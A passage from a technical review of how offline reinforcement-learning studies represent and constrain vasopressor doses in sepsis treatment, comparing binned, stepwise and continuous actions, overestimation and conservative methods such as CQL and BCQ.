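Neither side questioned the 25 actions, and researchers still use them. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a new algorithm on the same kind of grid. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a five-by-five grid and found that results varied widely with the evaluation method and the reward. In some cases, random policies beat the trained ones. A shared grid makes studies easier to compare, but it may still describe doses poorly.

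### Where the edges fall

Quantile bins give each non-zero dose level about the same number of records overall, though not in each state. Using them means assuming that doses are worth distinguishing wherever there are enough records to do so. The levels also have very different widths. In the AI Clinician, doses of 0.23 and 0.44 µg/kg/min share a level, although for the 80 kg patient they differ by about 17 µg/min, which is more than the starting dose on the norepinephrine label.

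The bin edges also depend on the cohort. A dose of 0.21 falls in the second non-zero bin in the AI Clinician and the third in Sun and Tang's version, so the same infusion can count as different actions in two studies that both use quartiles.

Equal-width bins instead assume that a given difference in dose matters equally everywhere on the scale. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, use them for norepinephrine, alongside a separate on/off decision for vasopressin. They divide the range from 0 to 0.5 µg/kg/min into three, five or ten bins and treat the centre of each bin as its dose. With *N* bins, each is 0.5/*N* wide, and a dose can lie at most half a width from the centre:

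$$\text{largest rounding error} = \frac{0.5}{2N} = \frac{0.25}{N}\ \text{µg/kg/min}$$

| Bins | Centres (µg/kg/min) | Largest error (µg/kg/min) | Largest error at 80 kg (µg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.083, 0.25, 0.417 | 0.083 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.025, 0.075, and so on to 0.475 | 0.025 | 2 |

At the label's standard dilution, 6.7 µg/min is 100 mL/h on the pump. Errors of this size matter most at low doses. For a recovering patient on 0.01 µg/kg/min, the nearest of the three centres is eight times the current dose, and a policy with three bins cannot recommend less than that. Ten bins are much better, but their centres are still 0.05 µg/kg/min apart, at least twice the reductions that nurses made in the Japanese weaning study.

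Using more bins also leaves fewer records in each, and bins of equal width hold uneven numbers of records. In the AI Clinician's data, a quarter of non-zero doses were below 0.08 and another quarter were between 0.22 and 0.45, a range nearly three times as wide. A bin of fixed width would therefore hold about a third as many records in the higher range as in the lower one.

An open-ended top bin is worse than any bin in the table because its rounding error has no limit. Suppose a patient in severe shock is on 1.2 µg/kg/min and the policy picks "above 0.45", which is consistent with the current dose. The software has to convert that bin to a specific dose. If it displays the median recorded dose in the bin, say 0.7, a nurse who follows it will cut the infusion by 40 µg/min in a patient who may be close to death, solely because of the conversion.

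A closed range limits the error only for doses inside it. Zou and colleagues clip doses above 0.5 to 0.5, so their ten-bin version puts a true dose of 1.2 in the top bin and decodes it as 0.475.

### Limiting the size of a change

Bins also put no limit on how much the dose can change from one decision to the next. With ten bins, a policy can recommend 0.025 µg/kg/min at ten o'clock and 0.475 at eleven. For the 80 kg patient, that raises the infusion from 2 to 38 µg/min. The jump might be right in a sudden collapse, but it can also happen without one. If two distant bins have nearly equal Q-values, a small change in laboratory results can be enough to switch the recommendation from one to the other.

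Stepwise dosing prevents large jumps in dose. The policy used by Zou and colleagues raises or lowers the current norepinephrine dose in multiples of 0.05 µg/kg/min, up to a maximum of 0.1 or 0.2 per change. This is closer to how staff work, since they turn the pump up or down from its current rate.

Limiting each dose change also slows the response. With a maximum change of 0.1 per decision, going from 0.025 to 0.475 takes five decisions: 0.125, 0.225, 0.325, 0.425 and 0.475. The patient reaches the final dose four hours after the first increase if decisions are an hour apart, and 16 hours after it if they are four hours apart. In a collapse, that may be far too slow. A maximum of 0.2 reduces the number of decisions to three but allows larger mistakes. The right limit therefore depends on the time between decisions, because a limit that is safe for hourly decisions may be dangerously slow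 for four-hourly ones.

A stepwise policy needs the current dose as an input, because "up by 0.1" leads to 0.15 for one patient and 0.45 for another. Zou and colleagues add the current dose to the state using one indicator per dose bin, set to 1 for the bin that contains the dose and 0 for the others. Two patients on 0.11 and 0.14 can still have the same state if both doses fall in the same bin.

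Many recorded dose changes will not match the steps. If a researcher rounds them to the nearest 0.05, a reduction of 0.02 counts as no change. A patient whom nurses weaned over a day in reductions this small may then appear in the data to have improved with no reduction at all.

Some changes are larger than any permitted step, such as the nurse's increase in norepinephrine from 0.05 to 0.30 in the earlier example. The researcher can discard the record, which removes an emergency from the data, or record the change as +0.1. Recording it as +0.1 attributes the effect of a much larger increase to a modest one, so the algorithm may overestimate the effect of small increases.

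Some steps are impossible from a given dose. For a patient on 0.05, a step of −0.1 would give a negative infusion rate. Zou and colleagues block such steps with a mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden in the current state. The usual way to apply one is to set the Q-value of every forbidden action to minus infinity, so that the policy never selects it. The mask has to apply during training too:

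$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a' \in M(s')} Q(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here *M*(*s′*) is the set of actions allowed in the next state. Without this restriction, the value of being on 0.45 could include the imagined benefit of a further step to 0.55, which is outside the range.

The AI Clinician's rule about rare transitions also masks actions, but it blocks them according to how often clinicians took them in that state. A mask based only on the dose range does not depend on the patient's condition, so it allows a step of +0.1 from 0.05 whether MAP is 50 or 85.

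### Turning a bin back into a dose

Training treats each bin as a label, so someone has to convert the recommended bin into a specific dose at the bedside, and that dose may be one that clinicians hardly ever use. This problem is best documented in mechanical ventilation. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that uses offline reinforcement learning to recommend six ventilator settings, including oxygen concentration, breathing rate and the volume of each breath. The project's data cover 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

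To measure the effect of converting bins back to numbers, Yousuf and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate how likely each combination of patient state and settings was in the records. They then took the settings chosen by a policy that outputs numbers directly, sorted them into bins and converted the bins back in four ways. They scored the results by average log-likelihood, where a lower number means settings less like those in the data.

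| Conversion | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin | −36 |
| Random values centred on the most common one | −262 |
| Mean of the bin | −619 |
| Random value from anywhere in the bin | −2,453 |

Even the best conversion moved the policy well away from the records. When the researchers estimated how well the converted policies would perform, only converting each bin to its most common value gave a usable result. The estimates for the other methods were far too high or did not converge. The order of the scores is probably more reliable than their size, since a model of the records is least accurate for settings that rarely appear in them. Choosing at random from the bin is also a harsh test, because a clinician would take the patient's condition into account.

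The mean can be a poor choice of dose for a bin because it may fall between the doses that clinicians give. Suppose that in the bin from 0.08 to 0.22 µg/kg/min, 60 records have a norepinephrine dose of 0.10 and 40 have 0.20. The mean is 0.14, which nobody gave, while the median is 0.10. This gives some support to the AI Clinician's use of medians. The ten equal-width bins have their centres at 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on, halfway between multiples of 0.05. If clinicians favour round doses, recommending these centres puts each dose as far from the usual ones as the bin allows.

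For norepinephrine alone, the harm is probably smaller than for ventilation. A dose of 0.125 is unlikely to have a very different effect from 0.10 or 0.15, whereas six slightly unusual ventilator settings can form a combination that no patient received. The risk grows when a policy controls several drugs or uses wide bins.

### Choosing several drugs together

Each extra drug multiplies the number of actions. Ten norepinephrine levels, vasopressin on or off and five fluid levels make 100 combinations, many of them rare in any particular state. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, propose estimating a separate contribution for each drug and adding them up:

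$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s,a_d)$$

Here *D* is the number of drugs, *a*<sub>d</sub> is the level of drug *d*, and *q*<sub>d</sub> is that drug's contribution in state *s*. The AI Clinician's grid needs 9 independent numbers per state instead of 25, and the 100 combinations need 15. Data from every patient who received a high norepinephrine dose help estimate that dose's contribution, whatever else the patient received. In experiments with simulated patients and real sepsis records, when data were limited, the method did better than treating every combination separately. Its policies also better reflected the effects of rarely used combinations.

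The saving depends on the assumption that the contributions add up. Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if each drug affects a separate aspect of the patient's condition, the rewards from those aspects add up, and the policy chooses each drug based only on the aspect that drug affects. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two vasopressors violate the first condition because both raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

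An inexact sum can still rank the treatments correctly, particularly when each drug helps and the combination helps more than the two separate effects added together. It can rank them wrongly when the drugs have similar effects. In an invented example based on Tang and colleagues' analysis, either more norepinephrine or a new vasopressin infusion would restore a patient's blood pressure, but both together would raise it too far and cause ischaemia. If the four options are equally common in the data, the best additive fit is as follows.

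| Treatment | True value | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.375 |
| More norepinephrine | 1 | 0.625 |
| Start vasopressin | 1 | 0.625 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The additive model recommends both drugs, although either one alone would be twice as good. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the formula has no term for the interaction between them. A designer could treat norepinephrine and vasopressin as one combined choice and add only the fluid as a separate term, but this would require estimating more numbers.

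Yousuf and colleagues combined the additive formula with a limit on the available actions. Their ventilator bins allowed 26,880 combinations, but only 1,870 occurred in the records. They removed the rest so that the formula could not recommend a combination absent from the records. However, a combination that occurs anywhere in the data stays available for every patient. The same rule applied to vasopressors would leave high-dose norepinephrine with vasopressin available for a patient with a MAP of 85, because clinicians give that combination in severe shock.

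### Doses the range leaves out

Zou and colleagues' dose range starts above zero, a choice they attribute to international clinical practice, and their patients were all receiving norepinephrine when shock began. A policy with this range can lower the dose but cannot stop the drug. With ten bins, the lowest dose it can recommend for the 80 kg patient is 2 µg/min, even after full recovery, so clinicians must decide by themselves when to end the infusion. The AI Clinician has a zero level, but its bins don't prevent it from dropping straight from the highest level to zero, and the norepinephrine label warns against such abrupt stops.

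The ceiling of 0.5 µg/kg/min excludes treatment for refractory shock, in which blood pressure stays low despite high doses. If a patient is on 0.8 and their pressure is still falling, clipping records the dose as 0.5. A policy that picks the highest of the ten bins then recommends 0.475, which would cut the real infusion by 26 µg/min. A stepwise policy that displays only the change in dose would do less harm here, because "no change" leaves the pump at 0.8. But its mask blocks every increase from 0.5, so it can only hold or lower the dose. A clinician would probably notice that a system never suggests an increase for such a patient, whereas 0.475 looks like an ordinary recommendation.

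## Choosing a dose from a continuous range

A policy with ten dose bins compares ten Q-values and picks the highest. A policy that may choose any dose between 0 and 0.5 µg/kg/min has to search for a good one, because evaluating every possible dose is infeasible, as Huang, Cao and Rahmani point out in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment* (2022). The software runs this search at the bedside and also throughout training, since the Bellman equation takes the maximum Q-value over all doses in the next state.

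The Q-network takes the patient's state and a dose as inputs and returns one number, which lets researchers search the range of doses. They either score a random sample of doses or train a second network to propose one.

### Scoring a sample of doses

The software draws candidate doses at random from the range, calculates the Q-value of each in the patient's current state, and recommends the dose with the highest Q-value. The norepinephrine model of Zou and colleagues, for example, samples 50 candidates.

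Suppose that the best dose for a patient is 0.20 µg/kg/min, and that anything from 0.19 to 0.21 is nearly as good. This interval is 0.02 wide, or 4% of a range from 0 to 0.5, so each candidate misses it with a probability of 0.96. The chance that all 50 miss it is

$$0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$$

With hourly decisions, this would happen about three times a day. The software can also give different doses when run twice on the same measurements from the same patient.

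The difference is usually small, because the nearest of 50 candidates is on average about 0.005 µg/kg/min from the best dose, or 0.4 µg/min for the 80 kg patient. It becomes serious when two distant doses, such as 0.08 and 0.35, have nearly equal Q-values. The recommended dose may then depend on which of the two peaks happens to have a candidate closer to it, so the recommendation can change by 0.27 with no change in the patient.

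For a single drug, a fixed grid solves this problem. Scoring 51 doses spaced 0.01 apart takes no more work than scoring a random sample and always gives the same answer. But the same grid for four continuous treatments has about 6.8 million combinations, so random sampling becomes more attractive as the number of drugs grows.

### Why the winning dose looks too good

Picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high by chance. Suppose several doses are equally good, and their estimated Q-values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. The highest of 5 estimates will exceed the true value by 1.16σ on average, the highest of 10 by 1.54σ, and the highest of 50 by 2.25σ.

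If survival scores +1, death scores −1 and σ is 0.05, the best of 50 doses looks about 0.11 better than it is. The Bellman equation then passes this excess back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99 and new errors of the same size at every step, the excess reaches about 1.1 ten steps before the last decision. A state with a true value of 0.5 would then be estimated at 1.6, although no patient can score more than 1.

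In practice the effect is weaker, because errors at nearby doses are correlated. A network that overrates 0.20 will probably overrate 0.21 as well, so 50 candidates contain far fewer than 50 independent errors. Adding bins carries the same risk. Going from 5 bins to 10 raises the expected excess by a third if σ stays the same. But each bin then has about half as many records, and if that increases σ by a factor of √2, the excess rises by nearly 90%.

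A common remedy is to train two Q-networks and use the lower estimate. Huang and colleagues do this, and *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a weighted average that favours the lower estimate. If the two networks' errors were independent, taking the lower estimate would cut the overestimate for the best of 50 doses from 2.25σ to about 1.2σ. Networks trained on the same records share many of their errors, so the benefit is smaller.

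### Training a network to propose the dose

The second kind of search uses an actor, a network that takes the patient's state and outputs a dose. Researchers call the Q-network the critic in this arrangement. If μ<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) is the dose that an actor with adjustable weights θ proposes in state *s*, training looks for the weights that give

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q\big(s, \mu_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

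Training alternates between the two networks. The software first updates the critic's Q-values from the records, replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with the Q-value of the actor's proposed dose in the next state. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower dose would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor in that direction. If the actor proposes a dose of 0.20, and the critic's estimate is 0.60 for that dose and 0.61 for a dose of 0.21, the adjustment raises the proposed dose slightly. Huang and colleagues used a version of this method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

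After training, an actor of this kind always gives the same dose for the same measurements, and it can output doses of several drugs at once without a grid. However, training follows the local slope of the critic's estimates, so the actor can settle on the lower of two peaks. Training also moves the actor towards doses whose value the critic overestimates as readily as towards doses that help.

### Drifting to the edge of the range

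Suppose that clinicians give between 0.05 and 0.20 µg/kg/min to patients in a certain state, and that the critic's estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.73 over those doses. There are no records above 0.20, and the critic may continue the line, which reaches 0.79 at a dose of 0.50. The slope is positive everywhere, so each adjustment raises the proposed dose until it reaches the limit. The true value at 0.50 could be far below 0.70. If the estimate sloped downwards instead, the proposed dose would fall to zero. Candidate sampling would have nearly the same problem, because the highest value on a rising or falling line is always at one end.

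The reward can also push a policy to the edge of the dose range, even when its Q-values are accurate. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simulated task of treating low blood pressure with continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor. The task's reward is designed to level off, because one that kept rising would make the maximum dose the best choice. It also includes a penalty proportional to the square of the vasopressor dose, so going from 80% to 90% of the maximum raises the penalty more than five times as much as going from 10% to 20%.

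Designers can keep the dose in range by clipping the actor's output, so that any proposal above 0.5 becomes 0.5. But clipping does not correct the drift. Changing a proposal that stays above the limit does not change the clipped dose, so the critic provides no gradient to bring the proposal back down.

Another method passes the output through a function that flattens near both limits, such as

$$\text{dose} = 0.25 \times (1 + \tanh u)$$

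where *u* is the actor's raw output. At *u* = 3 the dose is 0.499, and it responds to a change in *u* only about a hundredth as strongly as it does in the middle of the range. An actor that reaches the edge early in training may therefore take a long time to leave it.

Some actors output a probability distribution and draw the dose from it. With a normal distribution centred on 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 31% of draws exceed the upper limit of 0.5, and clipping sets them all to 0.5. A bounded distribution, such as a beta distribution scaled to the range, needs no clipping because it never produces a dose outside the limits. It can still concentrate near the upper limit if the critic's estimates rise with the dose.

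The limits of the range matter a great deal. In the data that Huang and colleagues used, the highest vasopressor level under the usual binning runs from 0.45 to 189 µg/kg/min. The upper figure would be about 15 mg a minute for the 80 kg patient and is almost certainly an error. If the range were set at 0 to 189, a random sample of 50 candidate doses would include none below 1 µg/kg/min about 77% of the time. Huang and colleagues restricted their policy to a safety range.

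*Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026), which uses data from 10,826 MIMIC-IV patients with septic shock, instead takes the logarithm of one plus the dose. This shrinks a dose of 189 to 5.2 and barely changes a dose of 0.1, so an extreme value stretches the scale much less. The paper also includes the previous vasopressor dose in the state.

### What continuous doses gain

Continuous dosing removes the rounding error of bins, so a policy can match the small reductions that nurses make when weaning patients. The apparent precision can be misleading, though, because the records are very unlikely to show whether a dose of 0.137 is better than one of 0.14.

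Continuous dosing also makes better use of records at similar doses. A network that takes the dose as a number can use a record at 0.21 µg/kg/min to improve its estimate at 0.23, with less effect on its estimate at 0.44. This helps most at high doses, where records are scarce. But errors also spread to similar doses. If a few doses mistyped as 0.5 make that dose look safe for recovering patients, they will also raise the estimates for 0.45 and 0.4.

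A policy that doses on a continuous scale needs an explicit way to stop the drug. A random sample will almost never include exactly zero, and the tanh formula approaches zero without reaching it. The policy could therefore keep recommending a dose of 0.003 for a patient who no longer needs norepinephrine. A designer can avoid this by adding a separate on/off decision or by setting a threshold below which the recommendation becomes zero.

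The ventilator study by Yousuf and colleagues suggests that the training method matters at least as much as how the dose is represented. They compared three policies, two of which output continuous settings directly. They measured how closely the policies matched the records using the same log-likelihoods as in their test of bin conversions, where a higher value means a closer match.

| Policy | Estimated value | Similarity to the records |
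|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| Continuous, actor learns only from recorded settings | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Binned | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| Continuous, actor follows the critic's estimates | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The binned policy falls between the two continuous ones. The continuous policy with the highest estimated value also chose doses that differed most from those in the records, although its training penalised uncertain estimates. Its estimated value may be high partly because of extrapolation error.

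Yousuf and colleagues also found that a plot of all recommended settings can hide such differences. A policy can recommend the right mix of doses overall but give them to the wrong patients. In their study, the overall distribution of breath volumes looked similar for clinicians and trained policies, but when the researchers accounted for each patient's state and other settings, the scores for breath volume were −12 for the first continuous policy and −168 for the second.

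### Early sepsis studies with continuous doses

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies* combined candidate sampling with an actor. It used data from the first 24 hours of sepsis in 6,660 MIMIC-IV patients, divided into two-hour windows. The policy chose a continuous dose for fluids and for each of three drug groups: norepinephrine and phenylephrine; vasopressin and angiotensin II; and epinephrine, dopamine and dobutamine. It also decided whether to give hydrocortisone.

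One network learned to imitate clinicians and generated several plausible candidate treatments for each patient. A second network shifted each candidate by at most 0.05, and the method chose the result that the Q-networks rated highest. The method would only imitate clinicians if it used one candidate and no shift, and it would search the whole range if the number of candidates and the size of the shift were unlimited.

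The policy recommended larger doses than clinicians gave for the first two drug groups and smaller doses for the third. It would also have started vasopressors more often. Clinicians gave one to 10.7% of patients in the first two hours, while the policy would have given one to 14.1%.

The study estimated survival from the Q-values, using the share of patients in the records who survived at each level. The clinicians' average Q-value of 13.19 corresponded to 81.3% survival, and the policy's average of 52.47 to 84.4%. The policy's average is hard to believe and points to overestimated Q-values, despite the use of two networks. Survival earns 25 points, and the rest of the reward depends on the SOFA score and lactate. Even a survivor whose SOFA score fell steadily from 10 to 0, and whose lactate fell steadily from 8 to 2 mmol/L, would earn less than 47 points in total.

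The study counted a recommendation as safe if it was between 70% and 130% of the clinician's dose, and reported a safety rate of 0.902. This rate measures agreement with clinicians, which the method already encourages by starting from imitations of their treatment. The measure also treats the clinician's dose as safe by definition. The ratio is undefined when the clinician gave no drug, and nearly 90% of patients received no vasopressor in the first two hours.

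Huang and colleagues trained their actor on data from 19,633 MIMIC-III patients, divided into four-hour windows. They added a penalty for moving away from the dose clinicians were giving, partly to discourage abrupt changes. The resulting policy chose a zero dose slightly more often than clinicians did, and large doses less often. Its average dose rose with the SOFA score, whereas earlier policies had often recommended very little drug for the sickest patients.

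The study judged safety mainly by this resemblance to clinicians. Overall dose distributions and averages are weak evidence of safety, for the reason shown by the ventilator study. Huang and colleagues were also sceptical of Komorowski and colleagues' method, which compared mortality with the gap between recommended and actual doses. When they applied it to their own policy, mortality was lowest where the policy agreed with clinicians, but a policy that never gave any drug produced a similar curve. Confounding by indication can explain this.

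The policy's estimated value matched that of clinicians and was clearly higher than that of random dosing, but giving no drug to anyone scored slightly higher than both the policy and the clinicians. Huang and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation error, since the critic had to estimate the value of a zero dose for patients in severe shock, who almost always receive a vasopressor. The penalty probably kept the actor from moving toward zero doses too.

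### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an actor can perform without constraints. The researchers built a simulator from 18,923 MIMIC-III stays, which predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases. They then trained actors in it to choose continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours.

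Some actors had to keep oxygen saturation at 92% or more and urine output at 0.5 mL/kg/hour or more. Some had to stay close to combinations of state and dose in the records (a support limit). The table gives the average change in vasopressor dose per step, in the study's own units, and how often the policy increased treatment when oxygen or urine output was too low.

| Restrictions | Concordance | Change per step | Increased treatment when needed | Simulated mortality |
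|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 48.1 | 2.5% | undefined |
| Oxygen and urine limits | 0.004% | 50.5 | 49.6% | undefined |
| Support limit | 57.1% | 1.24 | 36.9% | 2.32% |
| Both | 54.9% | 4.34 | 44.8% | 1.38% |
| Clinicians | – | 4.34 | – | 6.32% |

Without a support limit, the actors almost never agreed with clinicians and changed the vasopressor dose more than ten times as much from one step to the next. Their simulated patients became so unstable that the researchers could not estimate mortality. Yet one of these policies had the best score for increasing treatment when needed. A policy that increases and decreases treatment at random would increase it about half the time, so this score alone is weak evidence of safety.

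The policy with both restrictions reduced the number of unsafe oxygen readings by 49.8% and unsafe urine readings by 19.6%, compared with clinicians. Neither measure would detect ischaemia of the fingers or an abnormal heart rhythm. The 13 variables in the state do not include blood pressure or lactate, because Yan and colleagues selected the changing variables by their correlation with the SOFA score. The policy therefore chose vasopressor doses without the main signal that clinicians use to adjust them. The fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38% also comes from the same kind of simulator that trained the policy, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would be rewarded for it in both training and evaluation.

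*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy choose both the treatment and the time until the next decision. Because a patient can deteriorate between decisions, the method adds a safety margin. For instance, if lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by 1.5 before the next decision, the policy has to keep it below 7.0 at the current decision.

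The experiment tested eight actors in a simulator based on one representative MIMIC-III patient, with a limit of eight decisions. The table shows the share of 500 simulated courses that met the lactate limit, and each cell gives results for two algorithms.

| | Policy chooses the intervals | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| With safety constraint | 100%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 4.6% |
| Without safety constraint | 25.8%, 3.2% | 0%, 0.2% |

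In this simulator, a safety constraint worked only when the policy could also decide when to reassess the patient. That fits the evidence from insulin that continuous doses cannot make up for bad timing. But a lactate of 8.5 is more than four times the threshold in the definition of septic shock, so patients who count as "safe" here can still be very sick. The actors could also experiment freely in the simulator, and Wang and colleagues say the results do not address the harder problem of learning only from fixed records.

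Current work still uses binned doses alongside continuous ones. In 2026, Xu and colleagues used a continuous dose for kidney replacement therapy but kept the 25 binned actions for fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

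## Keeping recommendations close to doses clinicians have given

Picking the dose with the highest Q-value favours doses whose value the model overestimates, so offline methods usually restrict the choice. They can train a policy only to imitate clinicians, penalise rarely used doses during training, exclude those doses, or learn only from doses that appear in the records.

An invented example shows how much the choice of constraint matters. A patient has a MAP of 67 mmHg, and the records contain 1,000 hours in similar states. The norepinephrine dose was above 0.30 µg/kg/min in only ten of those hours, but the patients who received those doses happened to do well.

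| Bin | Dose (µg/kg/min) | Share of clinicians' decisions | Estimated Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30% | 0.55 |
| 1 | Up to 0.10 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 19% | 0.70 |
| 3 | Above 0.30 | 1% | 0.90 |

Plain maximisation picks bin 3 on the strength of ten records.

### Imitating clinicians

The simplest restraint ignores Q-values. A network learns to predict the recorded dose by minimising

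$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability it gives to the dose that the clinician chose. In the example it would learn the four percentages in the table and recommend bin 1, the most common choice. This filters out typing errors and one-off decisions, but the network has no way to learn that patients in bin 2 did better.

When doses are continuous, imitating clinicians can produce a dose that none of them gave. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, so if half the clinicians hold the dose at 0.05 and half raise it to 0.25, it recommends 0.15. A network that outputs a distribution with several peaks avoids this.

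### Penalising the value of rare doses

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Q-values but lower those of doses that clinicians seldom gave. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where the averages run over recorded states and doses, and *y* is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, calculated from the recorded next state. The squared term pulls each Q-value towards *y*. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all doses, so minimising it pushes down whichever Q-values are highest. The last term pushes the recorded dose back up. For a common dose the two pushes nearly cancel, while for a rare one the downward push dominates. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

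Minimising this loss for the example, with *y* fixed at the original Q-values, gives the following.

| Bin | Original | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −1.21 |

The weaker penalty moves the choice to bin 2, and the stronger one moves it to bin 1, which imitation also chooses. *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with a finite list of actions, the penalty is exactly the imitation loss for a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to its Q-value. Increasing α therefore brings the choice closer to imitation by giving more weight to predicting the clinician's dose and less to predicting the outcome.

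The stronger penalty also raises the Q-value for bin 1 from 0.60 to 0.73, though no new evidence suggests that patients do better on that dose. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the policy's average value an underestimate, but this guarantee does not cover each dose separately. Software that displayed these Q-values as a patient's prospects could therefore mislead clinicians.

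With binned doses, the sum has one term per bin and a computer calculates it exactly. Over a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral, which Kumar and colleagues estimate from 20 sampled actions, ten drawn uniformly at random from the range and ten from the current policy. Suppose the critic overrates only the doses from 0.40 to 0.42 in a range from 0 to 0.5. All ten uniform draws will miss that interval about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Draws from the policy will land in it only once the policy has started to move toward those doses.

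Luo and colleagues tested the effect of this sampling on a simulated point moving through a maze, using three demonstrations as data. The continuous version's performance fell sharply during training while its sampled penalty drifted from the exact value, but the discrete version remained stable. They acknowledge that more tuning might have prevented the fall. For norepinephrine alone, a fixed grid of doses would also avoid the problem, so this argument for bins is stronger when a policy controls several drugs.

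An exact penalty over bins still cannot distinguish doses within a bin. If clinicians gave only doses from 0.23 to 0.26 in some patient state, the AI Clinician's whole bin from 0.22 to 0.45 counts as well supported, so the penalty does not discourage a dose of 0.44. Luo and colleagues warn that coarse bins can mix supported and unsupported actions in this way.

The strength of the penalty, α, is hard to set. Kumar and colleagues tried adjusting it automatically to keep the penalty near a target. Q-values in their robot tasks fell as low as minus one million with a strict target, and rose above one million with a looser one on some data from human demonstrations. Errors that large are obvious, but a moderately wrong α could change the recommended dose, as it does in the example, and the Q-values would still look plausible.

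### Excluding rare doses

Batch-constrained Q-learning removes rare doses from the choice altogether. In the version for discrete actions by Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an imitation network estimates the probability *G*(*a*|*s*) that a clinician would choose each dose. The policy may then choose only doses that satisfy

$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} G(a' \mid s)} > \tau$$

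and it picks the one with the highest Q-value. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the Bellman equation, so an excluded dose cannot inflate the value of earlier states. A threshold τ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. Fujimoto and colleagues used 0.3.

In the example, the ratios for bins 0 to 3 are 0.60, 1, 0.38 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.3 excludes only bin 3, so the policy picks bin 2. A threshold of 0.5 also excludes bin 2, so the policy picks bin 1. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) includes thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 among the settings to search over in simulated sepsis. There is no direct way to find out from hospital records which threshold is best.

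The threshold also doesn't depend on how many records a state has. If a state has ten records and the most common dose appears in three of them, a dose given once has a ratio of 0.33 and passes. A network that learns from similar states can reduce some of this noise.

When actions are changes in dose, the threshold can also allow a series of increases that clinicians would rarely make. Suppose clinicians hold the norepinephrine dose in 50% of hours and raise it by 0.05 in 20%. An increase is then 0.4 times as common as holding the dose, so it passes the threshold. A policy could raise the dose six hours in a row, from 0.10 to 0.40, although clinicians choosing independently each hour would do so in about one of every 16,000 six-hour periods. Including the current dose in the state helps, because the threshold then compares an increase from 0.35 with what clinicians did at 0.35.

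*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced the original form of the method, which can be used for continuous doses. The early sepsis study that combined candidate sampling with an actor later used this form. Whether a rare dose is available depends on which candidates the imitation network generates. Drawing more candidates makes the search more thorough but also makes it more likely to include doses that clinicians rarely give. A dose range that clinicians use 1% of the time will appear among ten candidates about 10% of the time, and among 100 candidates about 63% of the time.

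Fujimoto and colleagues tested the discrete version on nine Atari games with 10 million recorded steps each. It beat every other offline method they tried, but in most games it did only as well as the player that produced the data would have done without its random moves. They describe the result as closer to robust imitation.

### Learning only from recorded doses

Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, never asks for the Q-value of an unrecorded dose during training. Instead of taking a maximum over doses, it learns a value *V*(*s*) for each state by minimising

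$$\mathcal{L}(V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\kappa - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

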